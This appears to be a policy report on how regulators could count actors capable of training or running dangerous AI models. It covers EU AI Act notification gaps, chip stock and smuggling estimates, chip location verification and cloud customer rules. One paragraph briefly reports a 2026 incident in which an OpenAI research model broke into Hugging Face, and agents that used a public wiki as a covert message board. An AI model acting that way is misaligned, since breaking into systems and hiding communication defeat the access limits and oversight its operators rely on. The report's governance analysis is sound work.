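In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims about compute and test results, as summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that providers partly decide what counts as "frontier" or as adequate safety. This discretion is less of a problem for counting, because 10^25 FLOP is a fixed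 number, but it would matter if a registry used a capability test that each company ran in its own way.

A company that never offers a model in the EU has no duty to notify the Commission, however dangerous its models are. The Act also exempts models used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It can apply to developers of open-weight models, since making a model available for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. But a fine would have little effect on a developer with no staff, assets or paying customers there.

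Registries and notification rules miss almost everyone who modifies models. The European Commission regards someone who fine-tunes a model as a new provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, far more than fine-tuning usually needs. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than enough to train a new model above the systemic-risk threshold. The one-third rule spares thousands of small companies a pointless burden, since most fine-tuning is harmless, but it also means the European list, once published, can't be used to estimate how many actors can remove a model's safeguards. People who only run a model don't have to notify anyone under the compute-based rules described here.

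### Models that developers never release

The European duties apply to providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore train a model with well over 10^25 FLOP, use it only internally and argue that it has nothing to report.

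The scope of that argument is unclear. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include internal use of a model when the model is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when its use affects people's rights in the EU. A recital to the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, exempts purely internal processes that do neither. (Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not themselves create duties.) The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which suggests that the exemption was not meant for them.

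A company might use an unreleased model to write most of the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe. It is unclear whether the model is essential for providing the chatbot, since the company could argue that its engineers could have written the code themselves. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question with authority, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

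The notification deadline makes the law harder to interpret. A developer must notify within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training, long before release. This works for a company that intends to sell the model, but a company that has not decided whether to release it, or never intends to, can claim that it is not yet a provider and that the two weeks have not begun.

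The incidents of summer 2026 made this a practical dispute. Huxiu argues that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face fell in the gap between the Act's definitions because it was a research model that the company never planned to release. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. The Commission has acted as though it has at least some authority. It demanded information from both companies, and in September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Neither step proves that the duty to notify covers unreleased models, because both companies also sell models in Europe and have good reason to cooperate.

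An unreleased model from a known developer affects a count of actors only at the highest levels of capability, because the actors able to run the strongest models may have them only in private. The more serious omission is an organization that has never released anything, such as a trading firm or a research institute with its own cluster. Under the current rules, such an organization could become able to train a dangerous model without any regulator having a reason to ask about it.

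### Audits, whistleblowers and fines

Self-declaration is more credible when false statements are risky, and in the EU they can lead to large fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with more than €500 million in turnover. Cornelißen adds that the Commission can impose fines for false or incomplete answers and for refusing access to a model. The Commission can also test models itself and, in extreme cases, withdraw them from the EU market. A large company with many European customers would therefore risk more by hiding a model than it would save in paperwork.

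Insiders are another check, because a training run above 10^25 FLOP involves engineers, suppliers and often a cloud company, any of whom might disclose it. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with model providers and another for companies that build products on their models. California's law protects employees who report serious dangers. These channels are the best way to catch deliberate lying about compute, since an engineer who worked on a run is likely to know roughly how large it was.

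It is more doubtful whether the AI Office has enough resources. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes the office's policy of starting with technical talks with companies and using formal powers where talks are not enough. Such talks can produce better information than a hostile audit, but they depend on the companies' goodwill. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes an official as saying in March 2026, before enforcement began, that larger providers had been hesitant to share information.

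All these checks work best on companies that the regulator already knows. An audit can show that a provider understated its compute, and a fine can deter others from doing the same, but neither will reveal a developer that has no European customers and has never filed a report. A whistleblower might, but only if an insider knows the duty exists and is willing to take the risk. To find such developers, governments need evidence that does not come from the developers themselves, such as the locations of large numbers of AI chips or a cloud company's records of who rented them.

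## Counting AI chips and finding where they are

Even a developer that appears on no registry needs thousands of AI chips to train a large model. The supply of these chips is unusually easy to follow. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that one company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and that Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on release. Sales on that scale show up in company accounts and customs records, which can be used to estimate how many chips exist but give much less information about where each chip is or who is using it.

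### Estimating the stock from sales

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, fills the gap with revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and occasional company disclosures. In its simplest form, the calculation is

chips sold ≈ revenue from chips ÷ average price.

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. It divides each chip's rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by the H100's rated speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from the rated speed.

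Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Together, these chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, because newer chips faster than the H100 offset older, slower ones. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing power. The 90% intervals on individual estimates typically span a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed shipments of its main chip families, and least confident in its Amazon figures.

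A chip that someone has bought may still be in a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

The stock is much larger now. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025, which implies that buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026, the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom delivered 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

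### Owners and users

Most AI chips belong to a few companies. Five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which run the largest data centers, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and all Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. That leaves about 24%, or 4.8 million H100-equivalents, for everyone else. Specialized cloud companies such as CoreWeave and the developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, own some of this, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the owners of a significant minority of the world's compute only as "Other".

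Some chips are easier to attribute to a country than others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that after 2022 Nvidia designed special models for legal sale in China, so analysts can attribute those chips to China with some confidence. Nvidia sold the older A100 worldwide, so China's share of those sales is much less certain.

Customs records offer a partly separate check, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI uses these records and data on China's own production to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number, which is higher than its share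 of compute because its average chip is weaker.

Large data centers are another source, since a site's power capacity limits how many chips it can hold. Epoch AI's data center records covered only a minority of the world's compute in early 2026, but they are useful for individual sites. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, by then the world's largest.

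Ownership is a poor guide to use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips. To estimate what developers use, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) combines power capacity, spending and company disclosures. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The figure for Anthropic is less secure and relies partly on an internal memo by OpenAI, its competitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

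| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 20% to 30% of the world's running compute at the time. Adding the two laboratories inside Google and Meta brings the total to about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the world's running compute if 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and about half if only 12 million were.

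Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the rest. Google and Meta use a lot of it to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and cloud companies use up to 5% of the world total to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Other likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and makers of systems for video, biology and robotics. This remainder matters most for counting capable actors, because the five leading laboratories are already on every list.

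### From chips to training runs

The formula that Epoch AI uses to estimate training compute from hardware (chips × time × rated speed × utilization) also gives the number of chips that a training run needs. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision long standard in training. At 40% utilization, it completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so one chip contributes

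10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A 10^25 FLOP run therefore needs about 3,200 H100-equivalents for 90 days, and a 10^26 FLOP run needs about 32,000. A developer could finish in 30 days with three times as many chips. Training at 8-bit precision roughly doubles a chip's speed and so halves the number needed.

Dividing the world's stock by these figures gives a ceiling on the number of training runs that could take place at the same time.

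| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Simultaneous 10^25 runs | Simultaneous 10^26 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million (end of 2025, slow installation) | 3,700 | 370 |
| 16 million (end of 2025, fast installation) | 5,000 | 500 |
| 50 million (rough projection for the end of 2026) | 16,000 | 1,600 |

Actual training is far below this ceiling. Many chips are used to answer users' requests, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and others are in groups too small for a large run. The ceiling is also a count of runs, and one actor can carry out many. Google alone has 5 million H100-equivalents, which would be enough for about 1,550 runs of 10^25 FLOP at once.

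The ceiling can be too low when actors rent chips. If 50 companies could each afford to rent the same cluster of 3,200 chips, all 50 are capable actors, although only one can use the cluster at a time.

The division does give an upper limit on the number of owners, since two companies can't both fully own the same chip. The 4.8 million H100-equivalents outside the hyperscalers and China could equip at most 1,500 owners for a 10^25 run, or 150 for a 10^26 run. The real numbers must be far smaller, because xAI and the specialized clouds hold large blocks of these chips and many other owners have only a few. Even so, the limit of 150 rules out the possibility that thousands of unknown organizations have the hardware for a 10^26 run.

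### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner doesn't name the source, but the number is consistent with Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90% interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many of these were recent, powerful models, so together they have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

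To reach this figure, Epoch AI first collected allegations from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 diverted or missing chips. Two cases make up over 80% of them. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia located about 86,000. Courts have yet to rule on many of the allegations, and a missing chip isn't necessarily in China, so Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for errors. It then scaled the result up, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. That share comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is the weakest part of the estimate. A true share of 10% or 80% would give a very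 different total.

The other approach starts from sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates.

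Part of the seller model comes from earlier work by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s (CNAS, 2025). They considered the listings patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

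| Estimate | Period | Smuggled chips (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 191,000–1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1.09 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because two of them are partly based on the third. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. This supports large-scale smuggling but doesn't establish the total, because some of those servers may have contained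 no AI chips and smugglers also use other routes.

Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia sold them to somebody, but smuggling makes the breakdown by owner and country wrong. Including the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025 from just over 5% to about 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI found from customs and production data.

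660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for about 200 simultaneous runs of 10^25 FLOP (range 90 to 500), at 3,200 per run. Few buyers seem to get 3,200 chips. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. With 300 H100s, a 10^25 run would take more than two and a half years, but the same chips could run over a dozen copies of a one-terabyte open-weight model at once. Smuggling in orders of this size therefore mainly adds actors who can run and fine-tune models. Grunewald told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that there are exceptions, including shipments of 10,000 chips that go straight into a data center. With 10,000 H100s, a 10^25 run would take about a month.

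### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favors timing the signals sent between the chip and servers at known places, called landmarks. Satellite receivers are poorly suited to the task because GPS signals penetrate data center walls poorly and are easy to fake.

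A landmark sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a digital signature made with a secret key inside it, which identifies the chip. The landmark measures the time t between sending the message and receiving the reply. If signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than

d = v × t ÷ 2,

because the signal has to go there and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 kilometres. Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A one-millisecond reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would therefore rule out Shenzhen.

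A fast reply from a chip to a landmark is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. Indirect cables and busy networks can delay a reply and make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply is weak evidence, and honest owners will sometimes fail the test. Replies to several landmarks help narrow down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

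### CSET's assessment of location checks

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the most thorough assessment of these methods. It compares timed signals with satellite positioning, network mapping, inventory software, and inspections in person, by video and by mail. It judges each method by its accuracy, its security, and whether outsiders can verify the result and repeat the check. Only timed signals and in-person inspections meet all four criteria.

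Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET as saying that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not to tell neighbouring data centers apart.

CSET describes the cost as feasible but significant. In the more than 10 million scenarios its researchers simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. Older estimates of the equipment cost are low. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers expected a software update to cost under $1 million. They expected the system to need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could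 give good accuracy worldwide. These sums are far smaller than $2.5 billion of diverted servers, but they leave out the cost of the inspectors CSET wants to send when a chip fails the test.

CSET thinks the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it, so the method can't detect a customer in China who rents a chip in Malaysia over the internet. A well-resourced opponent might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

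CSET recommends that a single body record every chip's intended location and update the record when the chip changes hands. This record could show which sites outside the United States hold 3,200 or 32,000 H100-equivalents, which no public source can do now. It would be useful for counting even if the timing checks caught few smugglers. It would add little information about chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

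### Nvidia's requirement and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces American export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and signal delays.

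Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, around 1% of the about 10 million AI chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what happens to a provider that refuses. According to Voltgrid News, only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support the signed reports the software relies on. The requirement addresses a real gap, since Megaspeed is the kind of cloud company it targets. But it might not reach a front company that buys servers and claims to use them itself, which is closer to what prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

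The Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced chips under export control. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House of Representatives. Chipmakers would have 180 days after it became law to comply, and would have to report suspected diversion. On 30 November 2026 the bill was still before Congress, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee three days later. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed by then.

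Supporters argue that BIS has too few staff to follow chips through chains of distributors and shell companies in several countries. They also argue that the checks are cheap because Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary keys. Opponents fear that foreign customers will distrust hardware that reports its location and buy from Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has responded that they contain no "kill switches" or backdoors. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill forbids such features, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them.

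People also disagree about whether the system would work. Industry groups called the requirements burdensome and asked for a technical review before any law. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated facilities where a location means little without context. That is a reasonable objection to tracking every chip continuously, but a weaker one to occasionally checking whether a chip has left the country, which timed signals do best. The 180-day deadline is harder to defend. IAPS thought the work might take as little as six months, which would leave no time for the testing period that CSET recommends.

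Changes in export policy may matter more than any of these arguments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the American government wants to limit China's access to chips. The government has since loosened some of its controls. But a record of where large groups of chips are would be useful for counting actors even if exports to China were legal.

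### Chips and training runs that these counts miss

Chips made in China are the largest group beyond the reach of American location rules. Epoch AI's sales figures include Huawei, which supplied about 6% of AI chips in 2025, but not smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Chips that never leave the country don't appear in customs records, so estimates depend on what analysts can learn about Chinese factories. For now, these gaps have little effect on world totals. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The effect is much greater within China, where Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main legal source of new AI compute, at least by rated speed.

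Epoch AI's sales data also miss older chips, such as the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021, because the data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. The stock of chips has grown so fast that adding the older ones would hardly change the world's total compute. It could raise the count of actors much more, since a university with a few dozen A100s can still run a leading open-weight model.

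The same is true of gaming cards, which the database excludes because they aren't dedicated AI chips. They are slower and lack the fast connections that large training runs need, so hardly anyone would use them for a 10^25 run. But one card can run a fairly capable small model. Chip counts are therefore a reasonable way to estimate who can train large models, but a very poor way to estimate who can run small ones.

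Finally, a developer can spread one training run over several sites. Chips in a run normally share their results after every step, and a step takes seconds. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, each exchange involves about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 11 minutes to carry that, so chips at separate sites would spend nearly all their time waiting. If each site trains its own copy of the model for several hours before combining results, the chips spend only a small share of their time waiting. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and the developer may need more compute to get an equally good model.

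Suppose this reduces effective utilization from 40% to 25%. A 10^25 run over 90 days would then need about 5,100 H100-equivalents instead of 3,200, and the developer could divide them among 16 sites with about 320 each. Nobody looking for large data centers would notice sites of that size. A record of chip owners would still show the total if the developer owned all the chips, but not if it rented them from several cloud providers. Larger runs are harder to hide this way. A 10^26 run would need about 51,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3,200 at each of the 16 sites, which is as many as a 10^25 run needs when it uses a single site.

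## Identifying the customers of cloud computing

OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller actors rent their chips, so a government that wants to know who is using those chips has to ask the cloud companies. Know-your-customer rules require a seller, here a cloud company, to verify its customers' identities and keep records of them. The United States proposed such rules for all foreign customers in 2024 but appears never to have adopted them. Its newer rules apply only to some exported chips, and none of these rules has produced a public count of users.

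### What a cloud company can see

In infrastructure as a service, a provider rents out chips, storage and network connections, and the customer installs its own software. The provider normally knows who opened the account, who pays and how, and which internet addresses the customer logs in from. It also knows which chips the customer used and for how many hours, because it bills for them.

A cloud provider can use billing records to estimate the most computation a customer could have spent on training. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. At that rate, a customer that bought 100,000 H100-hours can have performed at most about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A provider could use this calculation to rule out nearly all its customers as trainers of very large models without looking at their work.

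Network traffic gives further clues about what a customer is running. During a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results every few seconds, often for weeks. A service that answers users' questions receives outside traffic that rises and falls with the time of day. These patterns allow only a reasonable guess, since some scientific simulations also keep many chips in constant contact.

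A cloud provider usually can't see a customer's training data, model or purpose. Customers control the operating system and the programs, may encrypt what they store, and can rent whole machines on which the provider runs no software of its own. Some managed services reveal more, because the provider does part of the setup. But a provider that sees 13 chips busy day and night can't normally tell whether they are running an open-weight model to summarize patient records or to search for flaws in other people's software.

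This limitation matters less for counting actors than for catching criminals, because intent doesn't affect the count. Counting renters mostly requires knowing who each customer is, how many chips they rented and for how many hours. A bigger limitation is that billing records cover only customers who have already rented. A company that could rent 3,200 chips next month but has never rented any belongs in the count, yet it doesn't appear in any provider's billing records.

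### The American proposal of January 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report some of the models those customers trained. It was published on 29 January 2024, and a provider would have had to work through these steps:

- Find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons". A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If all of them are U.S. persons, the provider has no further duties for that account.
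- Collect details from everyone else: name, address, the places where they will use the service, means of payment, email, telephone number, and the internet address and time of each login. A company must also give its country of registration and its beneficial owners.
- Verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents or other methods, until the provider has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. If it can't reach that point, it must have a procedure for refusing, restricting or closing the account.
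- Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, and require customers to say when they add a beneficial owner.

Resellers complicate this because they rent computing power from a large provider and sell it on, so the large provider may see one account where there are a hundred users. The proposal required American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers ran the same identity checks and kept the same records. An American company that only resold another provider's service could adopt that provider's procedures.

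The last duty was to report when a foreign person used the service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as finding vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. The proposal set no compute threshold for these models. It mentioned models with at least tens of billions of parameters but left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules. It also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which on a plain reading includes fine-tuning. With a low enough threshold, the reports could have included foreign actors who modify existing models, who are almost entirely absent from the registries in Europe and the United States.

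The identity checks would have produced a far larger and less useful number. They would have applied to accounts of any size, including free trials, so most of the accounts would have belonged to people running websites or ordinary business software. Providers would have kept the detailed records, which law enforcement could have requested. Counting the actors able to train or deploy dangerous AI systems would have required combining those records with billing data on AI chips.

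The government appears not to have finalized the proposal. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not enacted. The proposal rested partly on the October 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. The government's 2026 measures use export controls instead.

### Export rules that reach remote users

For years, American export controls did not cover remote access to computing capacity. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country.

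The first rule of 2026 to require information about remote users also loosened export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to users in China and Macau. BIS now considers each application on its merits. Among other conditions, the exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its customers to keep out military users and other prohibited parties. The exporter must also list the intended remote users of the chips who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is there. The buyer may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

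This list has no minimum customer size, so a Chinese cloud company would apparently have to name even its small customers in China. The list is therefore unusually detailed, but it covers only chips sold under these licences. It leaves out users of Huawei chips, smuggled chips and chips China bought earlier. It also records the customers a buyer intends to serve, and those may change. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more licence applications a year. If each named 20 remote users, the agency would receive about 2,000 entries a year, many of them probably for the same companies. No total from these lists appears to be public.

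On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a licence requirement from November 2023 still applies. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo, even if the company itself is somewhere else. Exporters had begun to doubt this after the government stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule that had absorbed the requirement. The guidance also said that "bona fide operators" of data centers could keep using the chips they had, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it does not define that phrase.

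The May guidance treats a subsidiary in Malaysia as Chinese if its parent company is in China, which requires exporters to trace ownership. This rule helps with counting renters, but the guidance doesn't list them.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the remote-access gap with a rule filed on 16 November that took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the sender has "knowledge" that the data center will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a sender can't avoid the requirement by failing to ask. The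 rule covers data centers "wherever located" that serve these companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20 but incorrectly describes the rule as covering data centers located in them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to

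12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which covers the abandoned Biden-era rule, implies the same conversion, in which 790 million TPP equals roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

A 10^25 FLOP training run would take just over a year on 760 H100s at 40% utilization. A developer that wanted to finish in 90 days would need about four times the threshold, so the rule is well suited to catching companies that train at that scale, but poorly suited to catching those that only run models. A customer could rent the same 760 chips, enough to hold 58 copies of a one-terabyte open-weight model, without anyone needing a licence.

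Several details affect how many users the rule could reveal. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as one. It also applies when an existing data center changes its customers. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's claims about whether such services were legal before are contestable. Some operators may therefore prefer to end a service quietly rather than describe it in an application.

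It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers from restricted countries together. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If BIS adds customers together, three Chinese companies renting 300 H100s each from one data center would exceed the threshold, and a licence application might name all three. If BIS counts them separately, none would appear in an application.

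Finally, the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese video company could rent thousands of chips abroad for recommendations without a licence. The exemption depends on the purpose of the computing, which a provider usually can't see, so the provider would have to rely on the customer's word or negotiate a right to check.

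The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Those reports could improve records of where chips are, but they cover the companies that receive the chips, not the customers who rent computing from them.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Minimum size | Users it could count |
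|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers of American clouds and their foreign resellers | None for identity checks | Foreign renters, and foreign trainers of large models |
| Rule, January 2026 | Remote users tied to eight countries or territories, on chips licensed for China or Macau | None | Users named in licence applications |
| Guidance, May 2026 | Companies from restricted countries that acquire chips | None | No renters |
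| Rule, November 2026 | Companies from restricted countries that rent in foreign data centers | About 760 H100s | Large renters, if providers apply for licences |

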